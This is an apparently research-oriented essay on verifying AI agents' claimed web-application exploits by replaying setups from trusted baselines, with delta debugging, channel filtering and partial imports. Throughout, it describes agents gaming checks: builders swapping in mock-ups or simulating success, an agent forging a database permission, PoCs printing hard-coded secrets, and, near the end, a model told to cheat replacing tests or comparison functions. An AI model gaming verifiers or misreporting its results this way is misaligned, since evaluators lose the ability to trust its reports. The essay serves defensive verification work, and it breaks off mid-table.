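Unmet preconditions contributed to 11 of the 25 failures that Sajadi and colleagues analysed. Five involved logins or roles, three involved configuration or optional features, two involved missing steps and one involved session state. An attacker can generally supply a missing step or a session, but the categories don't show how many of the roles and settings an attacker could also supply.

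A second flaw could also let the attacker change the setting. If the invoice application had a flaw like Graylog's, the attacker script could create an administrator's token and use it to switch archiving on. RECEIPT would allow this because the script gained the privilege during the replay. But an attacker who can create tokens for other users could create one for the invoice's owner and read the invoice directly, so the replay would no longer be evidence about the archive page.

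Because the owner archives the invoice, it matters which passwords the verifier changes. Lyu and colleagues describe a design that changes the passwords of accounts above the attacker's role, but an implementation that changes those of all non-attacker accounts. The invoice example needs the broader version because the owner and the attacker are both ordinary users. If the owner's password stayed the same, the script could log in as the owner and read the invoice, so reading it would not prove that the exploit works.

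If archiving were already on and anyone could register and create invoices, the attacker could use two accounts instead of relying on a real owner. One account would archive its own invoice and the other would read it, which would demonstrate the missing ownership check. The verifier would need to accept this as a breach even though both accounts belonged to the attacker. Under a rule like *OpenAnt*'s, which excludes cases where attackers can affect only their own data, the verifier might reject the finding unless it treated the account that owned the invoice as a stand-in for a real victim.

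RECEIPT's victim actions run too late to set up the invoice exploit, although they otherwise look like a more natural solution. The victim is the owner, the verifier logs the owner in, and clicking an "archive" button is one of the permitted actions. But RECEIPT runs the attacker script before the victim actions, which suits cross-site scripting, where the attacker plants something and the victim then comes across it. In the invoice exploit, the administrator acts first, then the owner, and the attacker last. The attacker script would finish before the owner archived the invoice, and it could not wait for the owner if the owner's turn began only when the script ended. The owner would also find no archive button, because the administrator has no turn at all.

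A verifier could let the owner act before the attacker as well as after, but this would be risky if the agent still wrote the list of actions. Suppose the application also lets owners share invoices with other users. The agent could have the owner share the invoice with the attacker, and the attacker script would then read the secret from the ordinary invoice page, even though the application had worked as intended. RECEIPT's fixed vocabulary would not prevent this, because sharing an invoice takes only ordinary browser actions. The danger is smaller in cross-site scripting, because few ordinary clicks make a stranger's script run in the victim's browser. With access control, a few clicks can grant the permission that the exploit is supposed to do without, so somebody other than the agent has to decide what the owner does before the attack.

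## Who may supply the accounts, data and settings that an attacker cannot create?

In the invoice example, somebody has to specify what the administrator and the owner do before the attack. The evaluator can do this before the agent starts. If the flaw is public, a separate system can derive the setup from the published description. If the flaw is new, the agent may be the only source of information about what the exploit needs, so the verifier has to take the setup from the agent and check it.

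### Fixing the conditions before the search

Lyu and colleagues prepare each application for RECEIPT with a few short scripts. A download script fetches a pinned version of the source code, so every run uses the same one. A build script installs and starts the application with its baseline accounts. If the threat model requires more accounts, such as a low-privilege attacker alongside an administrator, a seed script creates them. A manifest file records the application's address, the credentials, the attacker and victim roles, and any features that let trusted users write HTML.

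These seed scripts create accounts, but one for the invoice application could also log in as the administrator to turn on archiving, then log in as the owner to archive an invoice containing the random secret. The PoC for the archived invoice would then pass, because the attacker would only have to log in and send one request. A PoC that relies on the forged permission would still fail, because the seed script never creates that permission.

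A seed script should preferably create data through the application's own interface. If it writes to the database directly, it can create records that the application would never produce, such as an archived invoice without an owner, and an exploit might work only on those.

The main drawback is that the evaluator has to guess which conditions will matter. An application with 20 independent on/off settings has $2^{20}$ possible configurations, which is more than a million. Switching every setting on doesn't remove the guesswork, because some settings exclude each other and an optional feature can hide a flaw as well as expose one. A reasonable compromise is probably to keep a few baselines, such as a default installation and one or two that resemble how organisations use the software.

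A richer baseline is also more likely to contain state that a clean deployment would lack, a risk that Lyu and colleagues warn about. They say false acceptances can also come from wrong roles in the manifest, most seriously when the "attacker" has a role that the application trusts to write HTML. They therefore take the roles from each application's security documentation, exclude those that the documentation describes as trusted to inject HTML, and freeze the assignment before each run. These precautions address wrong roles but do little about unrealistic state.

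Whether a finding counts can depend on which roles are trusted. In two of the findings that the paper presents as representative, the attacker is an administrator, once in Wallos (a subscription tracker) and once in Audiobookshelf (an audiobook server). The administrator is trusted in the invoice example's threat model, so a similar finding there would not count.

Replay cannot reveal a mistake in the baseline, because both environments share it. Suppose the evaluator's seed script mistakenly gives the attacker's account an "auditor" role that may read every invoice. The agent could then read the owner's invoice on the ordinary page, and a replay would confirm the "exploit". The evaluator can look for such mistakes before the search by logging in as the attacker and checking that the application refuses to show the owner's invoice.

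### Deriving the conditions from a public description

The description of a known vulnerability includes some of the conditions needed to exploit it. Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025), in *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, use a language model to extract a flaw's preconditions and postconditions from its CVE entry and related sources. Postconditions are the state of the system after the exploit, such as unauthorised access to data. The model uses the preconditions to choose the operating system, the library versions and the number of containers, and the postconditions to write tests that check whether the exploit worked. Their pipeline reproduced 71 of 102 vulnerabilities, and 20 of the 71 needed more than one container.

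Even a careful reading of the description can produce the wrong environment. One flaw was in sudo, a Linux program for running commands with another user's privileges. Debian's copy had a version number in the vulnerable range, but Debian had already added the fix, so a correct exploit failed until Lotfi and colleagues installed the original developers' version. Another flaw, in the networking library libcurl, is reachable only if the library was built with an Apple component for international domain names. This requirement was in one of the CVE's linked references but not in its summary. The pipeline also could not build that version in its containers.

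This pipeline would be a poor template for checking an agent's claims, because the same model writes the environment, the exploit and the tests, and combines them in one script. Lotfi and colleagues report that the model can "simulate" success. They added a review step after the model sometimes failed to follow an instruction not to write its own imitation of the vulnerable function. Seven of the 71 successes needed human intervention, and four needed a person to verify the result. They leave multi-step attacks to future work.

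In CVE-GENIE, Ullah and colleagues' reproduction system, a planning agent studies the project and writes down the "expected state" that the installation must reach. It can read files but not run commands. A second agent builds the installation, and a third reviews the build log for shortcuts. The researchers had seen builders replace the project with a mock-up, install the latest version instead of the vulnerable one, and assume without checking that a server had started. The reviewer also checks whether the builder deliberately inserted vulnerabilities. In tests, the builder usually fixed minor problems after one round of feedback, but more serious ones, such as mock-ups, persisted after five rounds.

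CVE-GENIE then writes a verification script that prepares the data, runs the PoC unchanged and examines the result. For a flaw that let anyone delete a dataset in an application called Lunary, the script writes an organisation, an account, a project and a dataset directly into the database. The forged invoice permission was also written directly into the database, but here the verifier writes the data, and none of it gives the attacker any rights.

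The test needed a seeded dataset because Lunary can apparently return a success code without deleting anything. While developing the exploit, the agent had received a success code after sending a deletion request with a random identifier, which presumably matched no dataset. But the verification script also gives the exploit the seeded dataset's identifier, which a real attacker would have to guess or obtain. The test therefore proves that Lunary deletes datasets without checking who sent the request, but it assumes that the attacker knows the identifier.

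TAILOR, the system in *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All*, separates the setup from the trigger more explicitly. It prepares a web vulnerability in three stages, which would apply to the invoice flaw as follows:

1. A **readiness contract** lists what the installation must satisfy before any attack begins, including the right version and all the necessary services. TAILOR first checks that the container is running and its port responds, and an agent then checks the rest of the contract. For the invoice flaw, the vulnerable version would have to be running and connected to its database.
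2. In **state initialisation**, a model works out the smallest set of accounts, sessions and other state that the trigger needs, and an agent creates it. Here that means accounts for the attacker and the owner, archiving switched on, and an invoice in the archive.
3. A **scenario contract** states the roles, the resources and the policy that connects them, as well as the evidence that would confirm or undermine the claim. Here the policy is that only the owner may read the invoice. The secret in the attacker's session would confirm a breach.

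TAILOR writes a scenario contract only if it detects that a case involves several roles or particular business data, which happened in 40 of the 86 recorded cases.

The scenario contract also specifies benign controls, which rule out innocent explanations for the evidence. For unauthorised access, the control is a similar action that the policy forbids and the application correctly refuses. For CSRF, the verifier must confirm that the protected value did not change before the attack or through an authorised action.

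Of TAILOR's 88 failures, 52 occurred while it was building the environment, so getting the software to run was often a bigger obstacle than working out the conditions for the exploit. An evaluator who supplies a working installation avoids much of that difficulty. But TAILOR starts from a public description of a known vulnerability, whereas the only description of a newly discovered flaw is the agent's own.

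### Does separate state preparation help?

*One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* tests this by rerunning TAILOR without state preparation on ten state-dependent web vulnerabilities it had already reproduced. The agent reported success on six, and the verifier confirmed five. The average number of tool calls rose from 70.5 to 83.6, which suggests that the agent had to explore more.

The drop from ten to five probably overstates the benefit of state preparation. All ten cases were selected because the full system had already succeeded on them, so it could not have scored higher on a rerun and might have scored lower. The comparison needs a second run of the full system on the same cases, which the paper doesn't report. Results from such agents vary considerably between runs. When Ullah and colleagues repeatedly reran CVE-GENIE on the vulnerabilities it had not yet reproduced, it kept gaining successes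 until about the seventh run. One attempt failed only because the agent had changed a system variable, and a clean retry succeeded.

Suppose removing state preparation had no effect, and each case had an independent 80% chance of succeeding again. Five or fewer of the ten would then succeed about 3% of the time. If the chance were 70%, this would happen about 15% of the time. So chance remains a plausible explanation for the result unless TAILOR is very consistent on these cases.

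The ablation also removed several things at once. Besides state preparation, the agent lost the scenario contract and TAILOR's guidance on whether to attack through a browser or with direct requests, and the verifier lost the related checks. The five failures had different immediate causes:

- One run stopped while building the environment, before the exploit needed any state.
- One reached the cost limit.
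- One failed during exploitation.
- One produced too little evidence.
- The last was the CSRF case in which the agent bypassed the victim's browser. This looks more like a problem with the choice of channel than with missing state.

The experiment does show that separate preparation is sometimes unnecessary. The five confirmed cases included a flaw in Mautic that depended on who owned a resource and one in OpenFGA that depended on an access policy, so the agent must have arranged the necessary state during the attack. The results are consistent with preparation helping in the other cases, but the size of the benefit can't be determined from them. Even ignoring how the cases were selected, the 95% confidence interval for five successes out of ten is about 19% to 81%. The sample also includes only cases where the full system succeeded, so it could not reveal any where state preparation did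 harm.

Ullah and colleagues ran a similar ablation on 15 vulnerabilities that CVE-GENIE had reproduced consistently, so lucky first runs are less of a concern. Without the planning agent that defines the expected state, CVE-GENIE still reproduced 13 of the 15. When they instead removed the agent that reviews the verification scripts, only 8 of the 15 reproductions were genuine, and the number of false ones rose. Fifteen cases are too few to rank the components with confidence, but the result suggests that an independent check on the test can matter more than a good plan for the setup.

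### Letting the agent declare what the exploit needs

For a new vulnerability, the verifier could let the agent propose the preconditions but not create them. The design below is an inference from the systems above, and none of these papers tests it.

Along with the PoC, the agent submits a declaration, which is a short list of settings and ordinary user actions. For the invoice flaw, it would contain three steps:

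1. The administrator switches archiving on.
2. The owner creates an invoice.
3. The owner archives it.

The verifier compares each step with a list the evaluator wrote before the search. The list specifies which settings may change, which values are acceptable and which role may perform each action. If every step is allowed, the verifier starts from a fresh baseline and carries out the steps itself through the application's interface, using credentials the agent has never seen. It then runs the attacker script under RECEIPT's replay rule, so the attacker must still create any further state through the web interface.

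The agent submits a description rather than a disk image or a database copy, because either of those could contain the forged permission among thousands of legitimate rows. In a description, the agent would have to write "give the attacker permission to read the invoice" as a step, and the verifier would reject it because it isn't on the list of allowed steps.

The list should exclude any action that gives the attacker the access the exploit is supposed to gain. The evaluator would therefore forbid the owner from sharing the target invoice with the attacker, even if the list allows sharing elsewhere in the setup.

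The agent also shouldn't supply free text. If it could choose the invoice's title in a test for cross-site scripting, it could make the owner plant the malicious script. The verifier can fill in such fields itself and put the random secret in the invoice. An invoice created during setup has a new identifier, which the verifier should give to the attacker script only if a real attacker would know it under the threat model. Otherwise, the script has to find the identifier from the attacker's account.

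An ordinary program should carry out the steps where possible. A language model could translate a loosely worded declaration into clicks, but it might take the same kinds of shortcut as CVE-GENIE's builders, and the verdict would then depend on the model's behaviour. With a fixed program, somebody has to write code for each permitted action, and a true claim will still fail if it needs an action the evaluator did not anticipate.

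### Checking that the setup is not the exploit

A successful replay with a declared setup shows that the setup and the trigger together produce the oracle's signal. It doesn't show which of them was responsible. The verifier can find out with a few extra runs, each from a fresh baseline:

| Run | Result for the archived invoice | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Setup and trigger | Secret appears | The replay did not demonstrate the exploit |
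| Setup without trigger | No secret | The setup alone produces the signal, so the claim fails |
| Trigger without setup | No secret | The exploit does not need the declared conditions |
| Setup, then the ordinary invoice page | Access refused | The setup may have granted the attacker access |

Running the setup without the trigger is especially useful when the oracle checks that something is missing. In the Lunary case, an exploit counted as successful if the dataset was gone from the database. If the script had failed to insert the dataset and had not detected the failure, even a useless exploit would have appeared to work. A run without the trigger would have exposed the problem, because the dataset would have been missing then too.

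If the trigger works without the setup, the claim may still be true, but the agent has declared a condition that the exploit doesn't need. The verifier can then confirm the simpler claim. If the trigger fails without the setup, at least one of the declared conditions probably matters, but the verifier can't tell which from this run. With a race condition, the verifier has to repeat each run several times.

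A false claim can still pass the runs that omit the setup or the trigger. Suppose the evaluator forgot to forbid sharing, and the agent declares that the owner shares the invoice with the attacker. The secret appears when the attacker opens the shared invoice, but not if the attacker never opens it or tries to open it before it is shared. All three results match those for the real flaw. The last run in the table, which adapts TAILOR's benign control for unauthorised access, distinguishes the two cases because the ordinary page shows the attacker a shared invoice but not an archived one.

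These controls require four replays instead of one. RECEIPT already reduces the delay by keeping a pool of application instances ready, and only claims that pass the first replay need the other three.

### When the proposed setting contains the flaw

A declared setting can be legitimate and still be the only reason the exploit works. Suppose the invoice application has a second setting for who can read archived invoices. The default is "owner only", but the administrator can change it to "all users". The agent declares that archiving is on and that all users can read the archive. Both are documented options, so the evaluator's list may well allow them.

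The attacker can now read the owner's archived invoice, but the replay shows no flaw in the archive page, because the administrator has set the application to let everyone read it. Every control in the table nevertheless gives the expected result. The secret appears only when the verifier runs both the setup and the trigger, and the ordinary page is still blocked because the new setting affects only the archive.

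The verifier can test for this by repeating the replay with the setting at its default. In the original example, the archive page never checks who owns an invoice, so the secret would still appear under "owner only". The claim would be stronger, because it would no longer depend on the second setting. If the secret appears only under "all users", the exposure comes from that setting.

Whether such an exposure is a vulnerability depends on what the setting is supposed to do. If the administrator's page clearly describes the setting as letting all users read everyone's archived invoices, the application is working as intended. But if the page describes it as letting all users search their own archived invoices, the code exposes more than the administrator agreed to, and every installation that uses the setting has the flaw. The replay looks the same in both cases, so someone has to read the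 documentation to tell which one applies.

A verdict should therefore name the configuration it assumes. An accurate verdict for the archive flaw would be that a low-privilege user can read another user's archived invoice when archiving is on and access is set to "owner only". "Any user can read other people's invoices" is too broad. Lyu and colleagues already label each confirmed finding with the roles involved, such as a low-privilege attacker and an administrator victim. The label could also list the settings, the data the verifier prepared and any identifiers it gave the attacker.

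People who run the software can also use this information to check whether they are affected. If the verdict on the libcurl flaw named the Apple component, most users could see at once that their build doesn't contain the vulnerable path.

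## How can a long interaction history be reduced to a replayable setup?

An agent can declare an exploit's preconditions only if it has identified them. After several hundred requests, it may have established only that the last one returned another user's invoice and that the same request returns nothing in a fresh copy of the application. Some of the earlier requests presumably created the missing state, but the agent can't tell which. If the whole session was recorded, a program can identify those requests by replaying parts of it.

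### Replaying the history behind a database crash

A fuzzer tests software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs and watching for crashes. *FuzzySQL* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer for database servers that uses a language model to write SQL, the language of database commands. Between test cases, FuzzySQL replaces the test database with an empty one, but it keeps the server running and stays connected. Server-wide settings, replication logs and other state therefore carry over. This is deliberate, because some bugs appear only after such state has built up.

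When the server crashes, FuzzySQL looks for the cause in four steps:

1. It runs the crashing test case alone. If the server crashes again, the earlier history doesn't matter.
2. If the server doesn't crash, FuzzySQL replays the recorded statements in their original order, followed by the crashing test case.
3. If the server crashes only after this replay, FuzzySQL labels the bug state-dependent.
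4. It then shortens the sequence. Working backwards from the last statement, it simplifies individual statements and deletes earlier ones, and keeps each change only if the server still crashes.

A verifier that stopped after the first step would reject every state-dependent bug. Chen and colleagues traced one such crash in the MySQL database server to statements from four separate test cases among thousands. The server crashes on an ordinary insertion after a read-only setting, an update of a table's statistics and a reset of the replication logs. Each statement is valid on its own, and nothing about them suggested that they were related.

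This crash also damages state that survives a restart, so later queries may crash the server again immediately. If a program that shortens the sequence only restarted the server between attempts, the leftover damage could make every attempt crash, and the program might delete the statements that caused the damage. Each attempt therefore has to start from the trusted baseline.

FuzzySQL found 64 bugs, and developers have confirmed 60 of them. The paper doesn't report how many were state-dependent. Its appendix identifies 27 that involve rarely tested database features, but such bugs don't always need a history, since one of the MariaDB crashes takes a single statement. The study is good evidence that a program can reconstruct a history-dependent crash, but it doesn't show how common such crashes are.

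A crash is also weaker evidence than a working exploit. The MySQL crash comes from a failed assertion, an internal check that developers often enable only in debugging builds. The appendix entry that appears to match it is labeled "Debug Build", so the crash may not affect ordinary installations.

### Delta debugging on eight steps

To delete statements, FuzzySQL uses delta debugging, a method that Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, present for shortening inputs that make a program fail. It needs only a list of steps and an automatic test of whether a shorter list still works. Testing every possible shorter list would take too long, because $n$ steps have $2^n$ subsets. Delta debugging proceeds as follows:

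1. Split the list into two parts and test each part alone. If one part is enough, keep only that part and start again.
2. Otherwise, leave out one part at a time and test the rest. If the rest is enough, discard the part and continue with the others.
3. If nothing has worked, split the list into twice as many parts and repeat.
4. Stop when each part is a single step and the test fails whichever step is left out.

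Suppose the record of a session with the invoice application contains eight steps before the attacker's final request:

1. The administrator switches archiving on.
2. The owner changes the display language.
3. The attacker opens the list of invoices.
4. The attacker edits their own profile.
5. The administrator adds a tax rate.
6. The attacker creates an invoice.
7. The owner creates an invoice containing the random secret.
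8. The owner archives that invoice.

Only steps 1, 7 and 8 matter, but the verifier begins without this information. It keeps the trigger fixed and shortens only the setup. Each replay starts from the trusted baseline, performs the chosen steps in order and sends the attacker's request. A replay passes if the secret appears in the attacker's session.

| Replay | Setup steps performed | Secret appears? | What the verifier does next |
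|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1–4; then 5–8 | No | Splits the list into four pairs |
| 3–6 | Each pair alone | No | Leaves out one pair at a time |
| 7 | 3–8 | No | Puts steps 1 and 2 back |
| 8 | 1, 2, 5–8 | Yes | Discards steps 3 and 4 |
| 9 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | Yes | Discards steps 5 and 6 |
| 10–13 | 1, 2, 7 and 8, each alone | No | Leaves out one step at a time |
| 14 | 2, 7, 8 | No | Puts step 1 back |
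| 15 | 1, 7, 8 | Yes | Discards step 2 |
| 16–17 | 1 and 8; then 1 and 7 | No | Stops with steps 1, 7 and 8 |

The search takes 17 replays if the verifier caches earlier results. Zeller works through the same pattern with abstract changes in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* and counts 19, apparently because two combinations come up twice. The three steps left after the search are the ones the agent would have declared if it had known what the exploit needed.

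For a list this short, it would have been quicker to try leaving out each step once, which takes eight replays and gives the same answer here. Delta debugging is more useful for long histories in which few steps matter, because it can discard large blocks at once. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, used it on a crash in the Mozilla web browser that followed 95 recorded user actions. Their prototype cut these to 3 in 39 test runs.

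The number of tests needed to reduce a history depends heavily on their results. For a history of $n$ steps, Cleve and Zeller give a best case of $\log_2 n$ tests and a worst case of $n^2 + 3n$. A history of 1,000 steps could therefore take anywhere from about 10 replays to about a million.

The result is "1-minimal", which means that no single step can be left out. If $T(c) = 1$ when the setup $c$ makes the exploit work and $T(c) = 0$ otherwise, the condition is

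$$T(c) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad T(c \setminus \{s\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every step } s \in c.$$

A 1-minimal setup is not always the shortest one. Suppose the administrator switches archiving on and off with the same button, and the history contains three clicks on it. Removing any one click leaves archiving off, so the setup with all three clicks is 1-minimal even though one click would be enough.

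### How shortening can change the claim

An unnecessary click in the setup does little harm. The problem is more serious when the shorter setup reveals the secret to a user who is allowed to see it. Suppose the invoice application has a different flaw that lets a user keep reading a shared invoice after the owner withdraws the share. If the verifier leaves out the withdrawal, the secret still appears, so delta debugging keeps the shorter setup. But that setup shows only that sharing works, so the claim that it demonstrates an exploit is false.

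The test must therefore check the policy as well as the secret. In this case, the verifier would discard a step only if the secret still appears and the owner's sharing list doesn't include the attacker. The evaluator's list of permitted setup actions would also need an exception, because it would normally forbid the owner from sharing the target invoice with the attacker at all.

This problem is milder for crashes, but a shorter input can still crash the program through a different bug. A verifier can reduce the risk by checking whether the error message or the crashing function matches the original.

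### What breaks the search

Delta debugging works poorly when steps depend on one another. In the example, step 8 can't run without step 7, so many combinations fail for reasons that reveal little about the exploit. Cleve and Zeller count such tests as "unresolved". They saw an extreme case when a new version of GDB, a widely used debugger, stopped working properly. They split the differences from the old version into 8,721 pieces, but most combinations of pieces were inconsistent and nearly every test was unresolved. Finding the one responsible change took 470 tests, but only 97 when they grouped the pieces by the function they belonged to. For a web application, a verifier could similarly group all the requests that concern one invoice.

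Changing identifiers can make an irrelevant step look necessary. Suppose the application numbers invoices in order. In the original session, the attacker's invoice from step 6 was number 101 and the owner's from step 7 was number 102, so the recorded request in step 8 archives invoice 102. If the verifier leaves out step 6, the owner's invoice becomes number 101 and the request in step 8 refers to an invoice that doesn't exist. The secret doesn't appear, and the verifier wrongly concludes that step 6 is necessary.

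The replay program can avoid this as an attacker script does, by reading new values from the responses. FuzzySQL has less trouble with identifiers because its own statements name the tables, whereas web applications usually assign identifiers themselves.

Timing can also cause errors in the search. A shorter setup runs faster, so a request may arrive before the application has finished processing an earlier one. If the exploit works only some of the time, the verifier may mistake a chance failure for evidence that the removed step was necessary. Repeating each test makes this mistake less likely. The mistake usually leaves the setup too long, because the verifier keeps a shorter setup only after it has worked.

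Background jobs cause a different problem, because a record of requests doesn't include what the application does by itself. If a nightly job moved the owner's invoice to the archive, replaying every request in the right order would still fail. The evaluator can run the job on demand and record it as a step, but only if they know it exists.

### Naming a state by the messages that reach it

*InterceptFuzz* (Siroš, Singelée and Preneel, 2026) uses recorded histories without working out which steps mattered. The tool tests network protocols in simulators that run all the communicating devices inside one program. It identifies each state by the exact sequence of messages that leads there from the start, rather than by a description of the software's internal state.

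For example, state 3 might be the state after messages A and B. A test input consists of the number 3 and a new message, D. InterceptFuzz sends A and B exactly as it recorded them and then delivers D. In replay verification terms, A and B are the setup and D is the trigger. If D reaches new code, InterceptFuzz can add D and the messages that follow it to its tree of known sequences, so later tests can start from there.

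In 24-hour tests of OpenThread, software for wireless home devices, the normal exchange had 4 messages, but by the end of a typical run the deepest state InterceptFuzz had kept was 46 messages from the start. InterceptFuzz found seven distinct crashes, which the maintainers have since fixed. A simpler method that packs a whole sequence of messages into one input found the same seven, though it found some of them in fewer of its runs. InterceptFuzz reached more of the code, so naming states this way probably helps, but it wasn't needed to find these crashes.

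The method needs no knowledge of the software's internals, but it can't detect when two sequences lead to the same state. It removes sequences that no test input uses any more but never shortens the ones it keeps, so a 46-message setup may contain many irrelevant messages. Delta debugging could be a useful next step for removing them.

A state number also can't be interpreted without the tree that defines it. Siroš and colleagues therefore provide a script that converts a crashing input into the full sequence of messages. A PoC needs the same conversion before anyone runs it outside the exploration environment.

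All of this assumes the target is deterministic, meaning the same messages always produce the same state. The simulators are deterministic because they use simulated time and fixed random seeds. Even messages with counters and integrity codes work when InterceptFuzz replays them unchanged. Siroš and colleagues exclude software that depends on real time or how parallel threads interleave. Chen and colleagues run their test cases one at a time so they can replay a crash reliably.

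InterceptFuzz doesn't check whether a replay has diverged from the recorded run. If it has, the tool delivers the new message in the wrong state without detecting the error. The researchers didn't measure how often this happens, but it is likely to be more common in web applications, which routinely use random tokens, the current time and background workers. A replay verifier should therefore compare each response with the recorded one, allow for values that are supposed to change, and report the first step that differs. This would show whether the trigger failed or the setup had already gone wrong.

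Testing a long history is also slow, because every test replays the whole sequence. Restoring a saved snapshot would avoid the replay, but the snapshot might be contaminated.

### Filtering a history by channel

The researchers could trust these histories because their own tools recorded them. A verifier can't trust a history that the agent supplies, because an agent with a shell can edit a log file or leave out the database command that made the exploit appear to work. The record has to come from something outside the agent's control, such as a proxy on another machine that forwards web requests to the application and stores each request, the account that sent it and the response.

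The verifier then replays only the recorded actions that came through channels the threat model permits. For the invoice application, it replays web requests but not shell or database commands. Neither Siroš and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues filter their histories this way, so the rest of this argument is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

The agent might bypass the proxy by sending requests from a shell on the server. Those requests would be missing from the record, and the fresh copy would not contain their effects, so the omission could cause a false rejection but not a false acceptance.

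Filtering by channel is not enough, because the account matters too. Every statement in the MySQL sequence can arrive over an ordinary database connection, so a channel filter would allow the replication logs to be reset, even though that requires a privilege ordinary accounts don't normally have. The evaluator therefore still needs its list of what each role may do. The verification environment also still needs its own passwords and signing keys.

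For the forged permission, the filter works as intended. It removes the database command that added the permission, so the replay rightly fails.

The same filter can make a valid exploit fail on replay. Suppose the agent switched archiving on through the administrator's web page but marked the owner's invoice as archived with a database command. The filter removes the command, so the invoice is never archived and the replay fails, even though the owner could have archived it with an ordinary click.

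Some other commands don't give the attacker access to the owner's invoice, but the remaining requests may not work without them. For example, the agent may have restarted the server so that a new setting took effect, run the nightly job by hand, or unlocked the attacker's account after too many failed logins. It may also have inserted test data that changed the numbers of later invoices.

A failed replay after filtering therefore shows only that these permitted requests, replayed in this way from this baseline, did not produce the signal. Another permitted sequence might still produce it. Siroš and colleagues make a similar point about their own crashes. Their tool alters messages in both directions, including messages from the victim's device, which a real attacker doesn't control. A crash that needs an altered message from the victim on one path may still be reachable on another path that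 uses only the attacker's messages. They say it is generally difficult to determine whether such a path exists.

The verifier can at least find out which removed commands mattered, if something outside the agent's control recorded them too. It replays the complete history, including the shell and database commands, in a separate copy used only for diagnosis. If the secret appears, the verifier keeps all the web requests and uses delta debugging to shorten the list of commands. If it doesn't appear, the cause is something else, perhaps a missing action, a background job or the timing.

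The remaining command is the one that granted the permission in the forged-permission case and the one that marked the invoice as archived in the archived-invoice case. Neither result is enough to accept the claim, because both replays were contaminated. The verifier can replace the archiving command with a permitted equivalent, the owner's click, and replay the new sequence in the verification environment. Granting the attacker permission to read the invoice has no permitted equivalent, because the evaluator's list forbids it.

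Somebody has to recognise that the click and the command have the same effect. A language model could suggest the replacement, since the verifier would still check it against the evaluator's list and replay it from a clean baseline. A wrong suggestion would usually just cause another failed replay.

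## When can saved state be carried into the verification environment?

Replaying a setup step by step can be slow if the exploit needs a lot of accumulated state. Suppose the archive page in the invoice application does check who owns an invoice, but switches to a faster search that skips the check once the archive holds 100,000 invoices. To rebuild that archive through the web interface, the verifier must send 200,000 requests, one to create each invoice and one to archive it. At ten requests a second, this takes about five and a half hours. The four runs that test whether a setup is itself the exploit include the setup three times, so checking one claim would take nearly 17 hours.

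Copying a saved archive into the verification environment might take minutes. Whether the verifier can trust the copy depends on who could change the application before its state was saved.

- **Baseline snapshot.** The evaluator saves the application before the agent starts, as RECEIPT does. The agent cannot have altered it, however much data it holds. It helps only if the evaluator thought of filling the archive.
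- **Exploration snapshot.** Somebody saves the exploration environment after the agent has found the exploit. The snapshot includes preconditions that nobody has identified yet, along with everything else the agent changed.
- **Partial import.** The verifier starts from the trusted baseline and copies in a selected part of the exploration environment, such as the table of invoices. This leaves out most of the agent's changes, but it can omit a precondition or let a forged value through.

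### What a replay from saved state proves

Let $s_0$ be the trusted baseline and $s$ the state just before the trigger. A claim of a working exploit has two parts:

1. Actions that the threat model permits can turn $s_0$ into $s$.
2. The trigger, sent in state $s$, produces the oracle's signal.

A replay from the baseline tests both parts. A replay from an exploration snapshot starts in $s$, so it tests only the second part. That part holds for both the forged permission and the archived invoice, so the replay succeeds in both cases. The snapshot contains the database values but usually no record of how they got there.

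A partial import has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the verifier imports only the invoice table and leaves the permissions at the baseline, the forged permission disappears. But each row presumably names the invoice's owner, and an agent with database access could have written the attacker's name there. The ordinary invoice page would then correctly show the invoice to the attacker.

An exploration snapshot also brings back the passwords, signing keys and login sessions that the agent has already seen, and the random secret in the owner's invoice. A PoC could then pass by printing a hard-coded copy of the secret, so the verifier has to replace all of these after restoring the snapshot.

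### Saving the environment after a confirmed exploit

TAILOR, the system in *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All*, saves an exploration snapshot of this kind. After its verifier confirms a run, TAILOR exports the current environment with the PoC and the evidence. Where it can, it pins public container images to an exact version and keeps the file that describes the application's services. For applications with several containers and persistent data, it also tries to copy the data volumes (storage that outlives a container) and writes a script to restore them. It marks incomplete packages "metadata only" or "portability unverified".

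The export suits TAILOR's purpose of reproducing publicly known vulnerabilities, because the flaw's existence is not in dispute and a defender mainly wants a running example to test a patch on. Contamination can still mislead the defender. If the packaged exploit works only because an agent inserted a row, it may keep working after a correct patch.

The package would not be enough to settle a disputed claim, because it preserves whatever the agents did while preparing the state. TAILOR's verifier replays PoCs before the export, but it does so in the target environment, where the agents also prepared that state. The paper acknowledges that reviewing the saved evidence "cannot rule out fabricated evidence" and relies on replay to test authenticity. Replay can expose an invented log entry, because the effect will not recur, but not a forged permission, which produces the same effect every time.

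Replay reproduced 36 of the 51 effects that TAILOR tried to observe again. The other 15 claims may still be true, since some attacks, like the passkey deletion, remove the conditions they need to work again.

### Passing only listed files to the verifier

Partial import has been tested more thoroughly outside security. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) worked with benchmarks in which an agent completes a task on a command line and a program checks the result. They moved the checking program into a separate container built from the original image. Only the files and folders listed in an output specification pass from the agent's container to the verifier's.

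Each task comes with a reference solution, from which their system derives the list:

1. It runs the reference solution in a disposable container.
2. It compares the resulting files with the original image to see what changed.
3. It adds the paths that the tests refer to and filters out temporary files and changes to installed dependencies.
4. It discards the container, so the verifier starts from the original image and not from one that the reference solution has altered.

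The first list of files to transfer is deliberately broad and usually includes the whole working folder. In one task, the agent had to repair a function in Astropy, a library for astronomers. The transferred folder contained test files, so an agent could replace the real tests with its own. The first fix cut the list to the one source file the agent was supposed to change and gave the verifier its own tests.

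The shorter list didn't end the attacks, because the verifier still had to run the submitted file. Code in that file could replace the answer-comparison function with one that did nothing. Later repairs therefore changed the checks themselves.

These repairs came from an attack-and-patch loop like that of Zhong and colleagues. The attacking model could read the verifier's source code and output specification. The loop accepted a repair only after a review of the change, a replay of known legitimate solutions and a new attempt to solve the task honestly. Zeng and colleagues ran the loop for up to 15 rounds on 102 tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna, then measured how often a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, could pass without doing the work. They gave Opus 5 three attempts per task and told it to cheat.

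| What the attacking model received | Original verifier | Separate verifier, generous list | After the repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
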